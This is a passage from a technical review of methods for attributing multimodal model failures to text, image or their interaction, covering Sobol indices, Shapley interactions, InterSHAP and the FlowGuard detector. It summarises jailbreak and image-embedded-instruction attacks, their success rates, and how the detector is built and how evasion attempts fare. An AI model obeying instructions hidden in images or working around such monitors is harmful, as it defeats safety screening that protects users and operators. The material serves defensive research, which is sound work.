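$$S_T = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_T)+\mathrm{Cov}(f_T,f_V)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{TV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_{TV})}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The formula for $S_V$ mirrors the one for $S_T$, and the three indices add up to 1. In the worked example with 90% matching, they are 41% for text, 55% for image and 4% for interaction.

The interaction share has fallen from 18% to 4%, although the model is the same and the second difference is still 0.52. When half the texts and half the images are adversarial and the correlation between them is $r$, the interaction variance is

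$$\mathrm{Var}(f_{TV}) = \frac{\Delta^2(1-r^2)}{16}.$$

As $r$ approaches 1, the additive approximation fits the common, matching pairs more closely, and most of its error falls on the rare, mismatched pairs. In the example, the interaction part is 0.026 for matching pairs and −0.234 for mismatched ones. A small interaction share in traffic where text and image are highly correlated is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them separately.

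Bénard describes the same effect for a product of two inputs. When the inputs are correlated, part of the product moves into the main effects. For $x_1x_2$ with normally distributed inputs, the interaction share falls from 100% when the inputs are independent to 36% when their correlation is 0.5.

With two inputs, the interaction share can't be negative because it contains no covariance, but a main-effect share can. If warnings usually accompany risky images, the text and image effects may partly cancel, and their negative covariance can outweigh the smaller effect's own variance. In *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013) split each first-order index into a variance part and a covariance part. In the worked example, the text's 41% consists of 20% from its own variance and 21% from the covariance, while the image's 55% consists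 of 34% and 21%. Chastaing et al. caution that the split may affect the conclusions an analyst draws, and that its impact remains an open problem.

The decomposition is guaranteed to be unique only if there is some number $M > 0$ such that

$$p(t,v) \ge M\,p(t)\,p(v)$$

for every pair. In words, no pair may be less than $M$ times as common as it would be under independence. In the worked example each mismatched pair makes up 5% of messages instead of 25%, so $M$ is 0.2. An empty cell forces $M$ to zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

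### Grouping and Shapley effects

Analysts can also treat correlated inputs as one group. The text-image decomposition already does this by treating all the words as one group and all the pixels as another. But combining text and image into a single group would assign it 100% of the variance and leave nothing to compare.

Grouping is more useful when there is a third input, such as a system message that the developer sets independently of what users send. Ordinary Sobol indices can then separate the effect of the system message from that of the user's text-image pair. For models whose inputs form independent pairs, Chastaing and colleagues (2011) describe a two-step version that applies the ordinary decomposition between the pairs and then the hierarchically orthogonal one within each pair.

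Shapley effects extend the earlier Shapley split of the variance to correlated inputs. The text's Shapley effect is the average of the variance it explains alone and the extra variance it explains once the image is known:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_T = \frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid t])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} + 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid v])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\right].$$

Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1 even when inputs are correlated. They also define a version for yes/no failures and estimate it from existing records, using similar past cases in place of new runs. In the worked example with 90% matching, the effects are 48% for text and 52% for image.

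However, Shapley effects still hide the interaction. They assign 50% to each input for both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ at every correlation, although the first has no interaction and the second is a pure interaction when the inputs are independent. They can also credit an input that the model never uses. With 90% matching, they would assign 32% to Model A's image, whereas the hierarchically orthogonal decomposition would correctly assign it zero.

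### Computing the decomposition from data

For years, the hierarchically orthogonal decomposition was difficult to compute. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, give an explicit method for yes/no inputs. For one text feature and one image feature, the interaction is a multiple of

$$\psi_{TV}(t,v) = \frac{\pm 1}{4\,p(t,v)},$$

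with a plus sign for matching pairs and a minus sign for mismatched ones. Dividing by the probability of the pair is what makes the interaction orthogonal to the main effects. In an average over the traffic, each term is multiplied by that same probability, which cancels, and the plus and minus signs then add up to zero for each text and each image. The four failure rates give four equations for the mean, the two main effects and the interaction.

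The solution is unique if every combination occurs. If some are missing, the method adds a penalty that favours small coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Ferrere and colleagues say it is an open question how best to choose among the possible decompositions.

A tester could apply this method directly to a multimodal model. The inputs might be whether the image contains a written instruction and whether the prompt warns against following it, and the score would be the failure rate for each combination. The 2026 method extends this to inputs with more than two categories. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends it further to numerical inputs and needs only the model's outputs, but its estimator is a proof of concept with no analysis of statistical error.

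These methods often save computation by keeping only main effects and interactions between pairs of inputs. This usually works well, but not always. In the 2026 paper, Ferrere and colleagues decomposed a model that classifies poker hands, and the main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in its output.

Bénard's TreeHFD works from existing records but decomposes only tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant value in each. TreeHFD uses least squares to split these predictions into main effects and interactions that are close to hierarchically orthogonal. On nine datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced the trees' predictions with an error of 0.1% to 3% of the variance. When a region contains no data, TreeHFD copies the value from a neighbouring region, so its result for an empty cell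 is still a guess.

To use TreeHFD on a multimodal model, a tester would need to train a tree ensemble as a surrogate that predicts the failure probability from numerical features of the prompts and images, and then decompose the ensemble. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, did something similar for a model that detects vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. They scored each detected object on 73 concepts, such as whether a road was around it, and trained trees to reproduce the detector's logits from a small selection of those scores. The surrogate explained 63% to 80% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class and the number of concepts.

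The unexplained 20% to 37% would be a serious problem for measuring interaction, because it is larger than the true interaction share in the worked example and a surrogate may well miss the unusual combinations of text and image that cause failures. Bénard and colleagues also used only main effects in their classification tests to keep the explanations short, but an audit would need the interactions between text and image features. The surrogate approach is therefore only a proposal for failures of multimodal models.

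### Two questions about failures

What a model would do with any pair of inputs is a different question from what produced the failures in a particular stream of traffic. Traffic records can't answer the first for pairs that never occur. A test of all pairs can't answer the second without knowing how often each pair occurs. The remedies answer different versions of these questions:

| Question | Method | What it needs |
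|---|---|---|
| How do text and image affect the model across all pairs in these sets? | Ordinary Sobol indices | New runs with independently chosen prompts and images |
| How well could a monitor predict failures in this traffic from the text alone? | The image's total index | Records with enough similar prompts |
| How much of the variation in this traffic would an additive model miss? | Hierarchically orthogonal decomposition | Records in which every combination occurs |
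| How can we divide all the variation in this traffic between text and image? | Shapley effects | Records with enough similar prompts and similar images |
| Would changing the text or the image have prevented these failures? | Second differences from a baseline | The recorded messages and new runs with each input replaced |

For a safety test before release, the first question matters most, because attackers can choose pairs that are absent from past traffic. After an incident, the last question is usually the most useful. In the worked example with 90% matching, the records show that 94% of harmful answers came from messages in which both inputs were adversarial, but not whether blocking the images would have been enough. To find out, a tester can rerun those messages unchanged, with a plain image, and with plain text. The harm rate would be 80% for the originals, 10% with the image replaced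 and 20% with the text replaced.

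## Interaction scores for a single image and prompt

Sobol indices describe a set of prompts and images, but after an incident, an investigator may have only one suspicious pair and want to know whether the prompt, the image or the combination led to the harmful answer. One pair has one score, so there is no variance to divide. The investigator instead has to compare the pair with a baseline input, which stands in for a "missing" prompt or image.

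### Four runs for one pair

Let $t$ and $v$ be the suspicious prompt and image, and $t_0$ and $v_0$ their baselines. Running the model on all four combinations turns one pair into a two-by-two table. In the worked example, the doubly adversarial pair can play the part of the suspicious one, with the plain inputs as baselines:

| Probability of harm | Baseline image | Suspicious image |
|---|---|---|
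| Baseline prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Suspicious prompt | 0.10 | 0.80 |

To get Shapley values from this table, we add the inputs one at a time in both possible orders and average what each one contributes. The suspicious prompt adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after the image, so its Shapley value is 0.34. The image adds 0.18 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after the prompt, so its Shapley value is 0.44. The two values sum to the total rise of 0.78.

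The order matters only because of the interaction. The prompt's two contributions differ by 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, which is the second difference $\Delta$, and the image's differ by the same amount. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, is an average of such second differences. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, define it for $M$ inputs as

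$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of the other inputs, and $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the second difference from adding $i$ and $j$ while the inputs in $S$ are present and the rest are at baseline. With only a text and an image there are no other inputs. $S$ is then empty, the weight is ½, and

$$\phi_{TV}=\tfrac12\big[f(t,v)-f(t,v_0)-f(t_0,v)+f(t_0,v_0)\big]=\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

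In the worked example this is 0.26. The ½ appears because the method splits $\Delta$ equally between two entries, one for text with image and one for image with text. Some definitions omit the ½, so interaction values from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

Wenderoth and colleagues turn the index into a percentage, InterSHAP. They subtract the interaction from each Shapley value, which leaves the effect of changing that input alone: 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08 for the prompt and 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18 for the image. For two inputs, the score is

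$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{|\Delta|}{|f(t,v_0)-f(t_0,v_0)|+|f(t_0,v)-f(t_0,v_0)|+|\Delta|},$$

which gives 0.52/0.78, or 67%.

### A published example, and three different percentages

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, applied the method to models that predict how long patients with a type of brain tumour will survive. The models combine an image of a tissue slide with measurements of gene activity. For a hypothetical patient, the model's risk score is 0 with both inputs missing, 0.4 with the slide alone, 0.6 with the genes alone and 1.05 with both. The interaction is

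$$\tfrac12(1.05-0.4-0.6+0)=0.025,$$

which the paper reports as about 2.4% of the total.

That percentage is slightly off because the paper's own formula gives the genes a contribution of 0.625, not the printed 0.6, which makes the share 2.3%. A larger difference from the original method is that Swift and colleagues divide by the full Shapley values plus the interaction, although the Shapley values already include the interaction. InterSHAP as first defined would give 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

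The choice hardly matters for this patient, since the model is close to additive either way, but it matters a great deal for the failures discussed earlier. In the table below, the plain pair is the baseline, and the Sobol shares weight the four combinations equally.

| | Sobol interaction share | Swift and colleagues' formula | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical patient | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
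| Worked example | 18% | 25% | 67% |
| Model C (fails only if both inputs are suspect) | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Model D (fails if either is suspect) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Model E (a photo prevents the failure) | 33% | 33% | 50% |

The first two columns are closely related. In a two-by-two table, Swift and colleagues' three terms are twice the text, image and interaction parts of the functional ANOVA, so their formula compares the sizes of the parts, while the Sobol index compares their squares. InterSHAP measures all effects relative to the baseline pair. It gives Model C 100% because the output doesn't change until both inputs are suspect, which is probably the answer an investigator wants. Like the Sobol share, though, it has no sign, so the investigator should report $\Delta$ next to it.

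### What a high score means

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data for which they knew how much interaction to expect. Each dataset had 20,000 examples, each with two vectors of about 100 numbers in place of a text and an image. In one dataset, the label followed an XOR rule ("exactly one of the two"), so neither vector alone helped predict it. In another, one vector contained everything needed. For the exact rules that generated the labels, InterSHAP was 99.7% on the XOR dataset and 0% on the other. For a small neural network trained on the same data, it was 98.0% and 0.2%, so the calculation evidently works when the right answer is clear.

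The other two datasets are more instructive. In the redundant one, both vectors contained the same information, so the network could have ignored either of them, yet InterSHAP was 38.6%. In the random one, there was nothing to learn, yet InterSHAP was 57.8% and the network gave its chosen answer a probability of about 80% on average. It had presumably fitted accidental patterns in its training data, many of which involved both vectors.

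A high score therefore shows that this model's output depends on the pairing of image and prompt, but not that the task needs both inputs, let alone that someone has tampered with the image. To interpret a score of 58% for a suspicious pair, an investigator needs to know what ordinary pairs score on the same model with the same baseline.

Noise can also produce a high score, because the score adds absolute values, which can't cancel. Suppose a model fails at the same rate whatever the input, and the tester estimates the four rates from a limited number of runs. The second difference combines four sampling errors and each main effect combines only two, so the second difference is typically $\sqrt2$ times as large. On average the interaction then makes up $2/(2+2\sqrt2)$, or about 41%, of the combined sizes, even though the inputs have no effect. More runs shrink all three terms together, so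 they don't lower this percentage. Before interpreting the score, the tester should check that the differences are clearly larger than their standard errors.

### Averages that hide interactions

InterSHAP also has a global version for whole datasets, which averages each term over the examples *before* taking absolute values, so opposite interactions cancel. Suppose a photo makes the model comply with half of a set of harmful requests, as in Model C, and refuse the other half, as in Model E. The second differences are +0.40 and −0.40, so the global score is 0%, even though the individual pairs score 100% and 50%.

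Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to keep random errors from inflating the score. They recommend the global version for datasets and the local version, which takes absolute values for each example, for individual cases. The local version was less accurate in their results. For the exact rules, its average scores were 96.9% and 1.8% instead of 99.7% and 0%. They attribute the gap to errors from masking the inputs, which average out over a dataset but not within one example. Swift and colleagues' global score takes absolute values for each patient before summing, so opposite interactions don't cancel.

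A global score can also be low when the interaction is strong in only a rare group of cases, even if no effects cancel out. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to identify four types of blood-forming cell from their proteins and gene activity, and the global score was at most 1.9%. But the interaction supplied 0.45 of the 0.52 rise in the predicted probability for precursors of B cells, a type of immune cell. Only 97 of the 7,132 cells were in this group. A safety audit that reported only the global score could miss a rare but dangerous combination.

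### Choosing a baseline

The score depends on how missing inputs are handled. For the XOR rule with inputs of 0 or 1, averaging over both values of a missing input keeps the output at 0.5 until both inputs are present, so the interaction is 100% for every pair. Setting a missing input to 0 instead gives an interaction of 0% for the pair (1, 0) and 50% for (1, 1). The published 99.7% fits the averaging method, and InterSHAP's charts also start from an average output of about 0.5.

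Averaging over a set of prompts and images also recovers the functional ANOVA. The output with everything missing becomes the mean $\mu$, the outputs with one input missing become the row and column averages, and the second difference becomes the pair's interaction term $f_{TV}(t,v)$, which the DIME method described earlier also uses. For the doubly adversarial pair in the worked example, this term is 0.13, and InterSHAP falls from 67% to 25%. Both InterSHAP figures are correct, but the plain baseline measures what this prompt and image added to an ordinary message, while the average measures how the pair differs from the rest of the test set, half of which is also adversarial. The plain baseline is usually closer to what an investigator wants to know after an incident.

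Swift and colleagues compared three baselines for replacing a missing input in one of their survival models. InterSHAP was 3.03% with the dataset average, 3.51% with another patient's data, and 12.13% with zeros. They explain that zeros move the input far from anything in the training data, and suggest checking high scores in other studies for the same problem.

In a larger comparison, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute Shapley values for single tokens to measure how strongly an input pulls a model towards the answer it would give without the image. On 100 questions, they removed inputs in six ways: hiding tokens from the attention step, substituting a padding vector or an average vector, and replacing parts of the image with black, grey or a blurred copy. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61. For wrong answers, it was positive with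 three methods and negative with the other three. But the ranking of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.947. Comparisons between pairs may therefore hold when the baseline changes, even if the level or sign of a single score doesn't. These scores were for separate inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about interactions.

The same experiment showed that a grey image is not equivalent to no image. When the researchers kept the question but replaced the whole image with grey, the model's answers diverged from its text-only answers by 3.27, compared with 0.37 when they hid the image's tokens instead.

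When the image contains an instruction, the interaction score can depend on the choice of baseline prompt. Suppose a model always obeys the instruction in the image when the user types nothing, but only 30% of the time when the user types any instruction. With an empty prompt as the baseline, the second difference is 0.3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −0.7 and InterSHAP is 41%. With a neutral instruction such as "Describe this picture" as the baseline, the second difference is 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0 and InterSHAP is also 0. The score is nonzero with the empty baseline because typed instructions compete with the one in the image, and zero with the neutral baseline because the wording of this particular prompt made no difference. The neutral prompt is therefore the better baseline for testing whether the user's wording contributed.

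### From whole inputs to regions and words

A score for the whole image can't show whether a line of text in the image was responsible. To find out, an investigator has to divide the image into regions and possibly divide the prompt into words.

In 2021, Fel and colleagues computed Sobol indices from a single picture with random masks. Each mask assigns every region a number between 0 and 1, and lower numbers fade the region further towards a baseline such as black. The masked copies provide the set of inputs that a Sobol index requires. For a picture of a lynx, comparing the first-order and total indices showed that one feature was important to the classifier only when an eye was also visible.

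These masks could be applied to the image given to a multimodal model, with the prompt fixed, to show whether the region containing a line of text drives the answer and whether that region's effect depends on the rest of the image. Testing whether the effect depends on the prompt would require randomly masking the prompt too. Fel and colleagues tested their method on image and text classifiers, which don't follow instructions, so their tests don't cover this use.

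*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures the interaction between each image patch and each text token. It removes patches by setting them to zero and words by replacing them with a mask token, then arranges the results in a matrix with one row per patch and one column per token. In one example, a model asked for the colour of the top of a bottle in a fridge answers "orange" instead of "white", and the matrix shows strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower down in the fridge. If a written instruction had distracted the model from the ribbon in the earlier example, the matrix might similarly show strong interactions between words in the user's question and the patches containing the writing.

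Their summary of the matrix, the synergy ratio, is less useful. It is the share of the total interaction strength that is positive. It averaged 0.515 on a standard set of questions about photos, close to the 0.5 that a matrix of random numbers would average. The ratio was 0.62 for the wrong answer about the bottle and 0.41 for a correct answer to another question. Wang and Wang tested three models on photos and captions, but not on instructions written inside images.

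When we measure the interaction between one patch and one word, each of the other patches and words is either present or missing. Shapley interactions make every *number* of present items equally likely. Banzhaf interactions include each item independently with the same probability, usually one half. (MultiSHAP's published algorithm draws sets uniformly, which is the Banzhaf rule, although the paper also describes sampling by size.) With half of the items missing, an image may be unrecognisable. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the tester choose the probability $p$ of including each item, and a higher $p$ keeps the masked inputs closer to normal ones.

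Their method, FIxLIP, explains encoders such as CLIP, which take an image and a caption and return a number for how well they match. It fits the formula

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

to the model's outputs by least squares, where $M$ is the set of patches and words that are present. The coefficients $e_{ij}$ are the interactions, including those between two patches or two words. To check them, the researchers put four photos of different objects into one image and measured how much of the explanation linked each object's name to the right photo. With $p=0.7$ the score was 0.85, where random explanations would score 0.25. A standard heatmap method, which gives each patch and word a single value, scored only 0.28.

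FIxLIP has been applied to images that contain writing. In one example, the strongest interaction links the word "doll" in the caption to a patch of the image that reads "dollar", apparently because the encoder matched the letters instead of the object. This is the most relevant evidence from these methods, but it consists of a few illustrations. The encoders only measure the similarity between an image and a text, so the examples can't show whether a model would follow a written instruction.

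Text in an image is also hard to measure with any method that masks patches at random. Suppose an instruction spans eight patches and the model can follow it only if all eight are legible. Then the interaction between any one of these patches and a word in the prompt can appear only when the other seven are present. This happens in 0.8% of random sets with $p=0.5$, 8% with $p=0.7$, and 12.5% with Shapley weights. An instruction that fully controls the answer could therefore produce only small scores in the matrix, spread over eight rows.

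### Reducing the number of runs

Exact Shapley interactions require a run for every possible set of present inputs, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ inputs. Treating the text and the image as one input each requires four runs. Swift and colleagues used this approach to analyse 575 patients in about three minutes per model. But splitting an image into 49 patches and a prompt into ten words gives 59 inputs, which would require $2^{59}$ runs, or nearly 600 million billion.

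MultiSHAP samples 128 sets and evaluates the patch-word pairs in each. For an input with 49 patches and 10 words, this takes 128 × 49 × 10 = 62,720 runs by the paper's count. A small model on a laptop processed an example in 70 seconds, but a model called once per second would need over 17 hours. Swift and colleagues gave up on a patch-level analysis that needed more than 50,000 runs per patient. These counts apply only when the model returns a probability. If it returns only an answer, each set needs repeated runs.

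Baniecki and colleagues save time by masking images and captions separately. An encoder such as CLIP processes the two independently, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million similarity scores from only 2,000 encodings. The method cut the time for the model runs by a factor of more than 20 and the total time by a factor of about 5. Multimodal models that generate answers can't save time this way, because they process image and text as one sequence, so each combination needs its own run.

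Proxy methods replace most of the model runs with predictions from a simpler model. *ProxySHAP* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*) runs the original model on a sample of input subsets and trains decision trees to predict its output from which inputs are present. It then quickly computes the trees' exact interactions. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 patches and words, it gave better explanations than FIxLIP's original regression with 1,000 to 100,000 model runs.

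The trees' interactions may differ from the original model's. Thies and colleagues can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors, but the correction adds variance that grows with the number of inputs. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, and it didn't help on CLIP. Without the correction, the interaction of a patch and a word is exactly zero if no branch of any tree uses both. The trees could easily fail to capture an instruction that covers eight patches and is almost never fully visible in the sample, so a zero is weak evidence that the writing had no effect.

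Amortised methods do most of the computation in advance. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues train a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict Shapley values from a multimodal model's internal vectors. Explaining a new example takes two runs of the multimodal model and 0.13 seconds, compared with 1,500 runs and 23 seconds for the standard sampling method. The paper reports this as a 187-fold speed-up, and the scores correlate at about 0.99 with those of the slower method. Preparing the training data took 512 runs for each of roughly 9,800 examples, or about 5 million in total. Seq2SHAP therefore uses fewer runs overall only after some 3,300 explanations, so it suits continuous monitoring better than a single investigation.

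Seq2SHAP predicts the contributions of single tokens, not their interactions, so it can't show whether the effect of a written instruction depended on the prompt. For fine-tuning, the same researchers use a two-input version that takes four runs: with both inputs, with text only, with the image only and with neither. The second difference can be computed from those four outputs without further runs, although it can't be recovered from the two Shapley values alone.

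For one suspicious line of text, it may be simplest to treat the whole line as a single input, so that masking cannot leave the instruction half legible. The prompt, the line and the rest of the image are then three inputs with eight combinations. At 75 runs per combination, as in the earlier estimate for yes/no answers, the test takes 600 calls. The investigator can run it once with the line erased as the baseline and again with a harmless sentence in its place. The second baseline separates the effect of what the line says from the effect of having any text there. None of the studies above has run this test.

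## FlowGuard, a detector that compares text-only, image-only and joint predictions

A service that screens every message can make only a few model calls for each one, not the 600 that an investigator can use on one suspicious line of text. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowGuard, a detector that runs the model three times, on the text alone, on the image alone and on both. It blocks the answer if the three predictions relate to each other in an unusual way. This makes it the closest existing system to a real-time detector of text-image interaction, although its most important measure isn't an interaction in the sense used so far.

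### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

FlowGuard borrows its design from partial information decomposition (PID), which divides up the information that two inputs give about an output. Information here means a fall in entropy. The entropy of a prediction $P$ is

$$H(P)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

which is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. The information $I$ that an input gives about the output $Y$ is the average fall in entropy when we learn that input. For a text $T$ and an image $V$, PID requires

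$$I(Y;T)=R+U_T,\qquad I(Y;V)=R+U_V,$$
$$I(Y;T,V)=R+U_T+U_V+S.$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either input can supply. $U_T$ and $U_V$ are the information unique to the text and to the image, and $S$ is synergistic information, which requires both inputs.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so PID needs one more definition, as Barrett (2014) points out in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*. Researchers have proposed several. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses one that keeps each input's own relationship with the output but lets the pairing of the inputs vary. It finds the pairing in which the two inputs together give the least information about the output, and defines synergy as the additional information the real pairing gives.

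If a model gives a harmful answer exactly when text and image are both suspect, and each is suspect half the time, its output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. For this "and" pattern, Liang and colleagues give exact values of 0.31 bits for redundancy, 0 for unique information and 0.5 for synergy. Synergy is therefore 62% of the information, whereas the Sobol interaction share is 33%. The PID values and the Sobol shares are both the same for "or" as for "and". When the answer is harmful if exactly one of the two inputs is suspect, the synergy share and the Sobol interaction share are both 100%.

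In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied PID to 26 multimodal models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. To approximate a model's prediction from one input, they replaced the other input's vectors with random noise of the same average and spread. Models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The rank correlation was 0.81 on a test of general visual reasoning and 0.74 on a test of whether objects are present, but only 0.40 on medical questions.

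Fang, Zhang and colleagues repeated this analysis with 20 models and six benchmarks in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (ICML 2026). Synergy was larger than text-unique information on three benchmarks. On the other three, which included college-level and medical questions, text-unique information made up more than 60% of the total.

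Their main experiments use models that also take video and sound. In one example, they kept a music video fixed and changed the question from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to which instrument was playing. The synergy between picture and sound in the model's later layers fell substantially. How much a model combines its inputs therefore depends on the question, even without an attack, and high synergy is normal on ordinary visual questions.

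Both studies need a short list of possible answers and estimate PID over a whole dataset. Fang and colleagues note that a formal theory of PID for single examples is still an open problem. FlowGuard has to judge single messages, so Yeon and colleagues replace PID with four simpler quantities meant to play the same roles.

### From three runs to four numbers

For each message, FlowGuard records the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer in three conditions:

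1. The user's text without the image, giving $P_t$.
2. The image with a fixed neutral prompt, "Describe this image", giving $P_v$.
3. The user's text and image together, giving $P_{mm}$.

The first token often shows whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Yeon and colleagues also tried reading the first ten tokens, which raised detection accuracy only slightly and took ten times as long.

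Two of the four features measure how far the joint prediction moves from each single-input prediction:

$$U_v=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_t),\qquad U_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_v).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ is large when $P$ gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under $Q$. $U_v$ is named for the image because it compares the joint prediction with the text-only one to show what adding the image changed.

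The third feature, called redundancy, measures how well the two single-input predictions agree:

$$R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v).$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1, so $R$ is 1 when the predictions are identical. The fourth feature, called synergy, is the fall in entropy when the model gets both inputs:

$$S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_{mm}).$$

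It is positive when the joint prediction is more certain than the average of the other two and negative when it is less certain. Unlike the four parts of PID, these features don't add up to a total.

FlowGuard then uses an isolation forest to test whether the four numbers are unusual. The forest has 100 random trees, each of which splits the training examples at random values until every example is alone. An unusual example is isolated after few splits. The anomaly score is $2^{-h/c}$, where $h$ is the average number of splits and $c$ is the number expected by chance. FlowGuard blocks the answer when the score exceeds 0.5.

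Yeon and colleagues trained one forest per model on 10,000 ordinary question-image pairs from VQAv2, the dataset that Hessel and Lee used to test EMAP. About 2,000 pairs would have been enough. The training data included no attacks, so each forest learned only what is normal for these questions.

### How well it works

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, with nine kinds of jailbreak and three collections of harmful requests. FlowGuard kept the attack success rate at or below 14.2% for every attack, while the most effective attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence. The following table gives the results for one of the collections, MM-SafetyBench. The fourth column is the third divided by the second, which is the fraction of each attack's original successes that remained.

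| What the attack alters | Success without defence | Success with FlowGuard | Fraction remaining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain harmful request) | 38% | 3% | 8% | 0.97 |
| Text only | 52–58% | 9–14% | 18–24% | 0.90–0.93 |
| Image only | 51–84% | 6–7% | 9–12% | 0.95 |
| Text and image | 87–96% | 8–9% | 9–10% | 0.93–0.94 |

AUROC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall average was 0.942. In a separate comparison of detection algorithms, Yeon and colleagues report lower values for the same detector, between 0.878 and 0.915 on the three collections, and don't explain the difference.

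FlowGuard is weakest against text-only attacks. Up to a quarter of the text-only attacks that would have worked without it still succeeded, compared with about a tenth of the attacks that altered both text and image. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, did better on the text-only attacks in this collection, which succeeded 6% to 9% of the time. It did worse on attacks that altered both inputs, one of which still succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 9% under FlowGuard. Yeon and colleagues suggest combining FlowGuard with a defence designed for text.

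FlowGuard wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless inputs. That is low for a benchmark but could be a nuisance in a busy service. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would block about 24 harmless messages for every attack it stops. Its three runs took about 1.3 seconds per input, not counting the time to generate the answer, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4 and 4.5 to 8.5 seconds for two defences that regenerate or clean up images.

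Results on other models were similar. The nine attacks succeeded on average 7.9% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with an added vision encoder, compared with about 9% for LLaVA and 10.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers could see probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest. The method needs at least some token probabilities, so an API that returns only text would not be enough. All these models are well behind current ones, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token of that reasoning may reveal much less about whether the model will comply than the first token of a direct answer.

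Attacks that Yeon and colleagues tuned to evade the detector went unnoticed only when they had also mostly stopped working.

Synergy was the most useful feature for catching attacks. Removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.125 on one collection and 0.110 on another, and synergy alone scored above 0.88 on all three collections. Redundancy alone scored about 0.32 on the collection whose harm is spread across text and image. A score below 0.5 means text-only and image-only predictions agreed *more* for those attacks than for harmless inputs. $U_v$ mattered mainly for harmless but blurry or badly framed photos taken by blind people, where removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.150.

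### Does its synergy measure interaction?

The first reason for doubt is the sign of the interaction. When harm requires both inputs, the second difference is positive and PID synergy is high, but FlowGuard distinguishes attacks by their low synergy. In a test with 200 harmful requests, synergy averaged −0.31 under attack and +0.42 on matched harmless inputs.

A simple example shows that neither value requires an interaction. Suppose the model chooses between two first tokens, and each has a probability of 0.5 when both inputs are missing. The text alone raises the first token to 0.8, and so does the image alone. On the log-odds scale, each input adds $\ln 4$. If the effects simply add, the joint log-odds are $2\ln 4=\ln 16$, which is a probability of $16/17$, or 0.94. The entropy falls from 0.72 bits for each input alone to 0.32 bits for both, so

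$$S=0.72-0.32=0.40\text{ bits},$$

although the log-odds interaction is exactly zero. The table adds two more cases with the same baseline.

| | Text alone | Image alone | Both | FlowGuard's synergy | Second difference, log-odds | Second difference, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs agree, effects add | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Inputs conflict, effects add | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |
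| Inputs agree, but the pair reverses the answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −4.16 | −0.90 |

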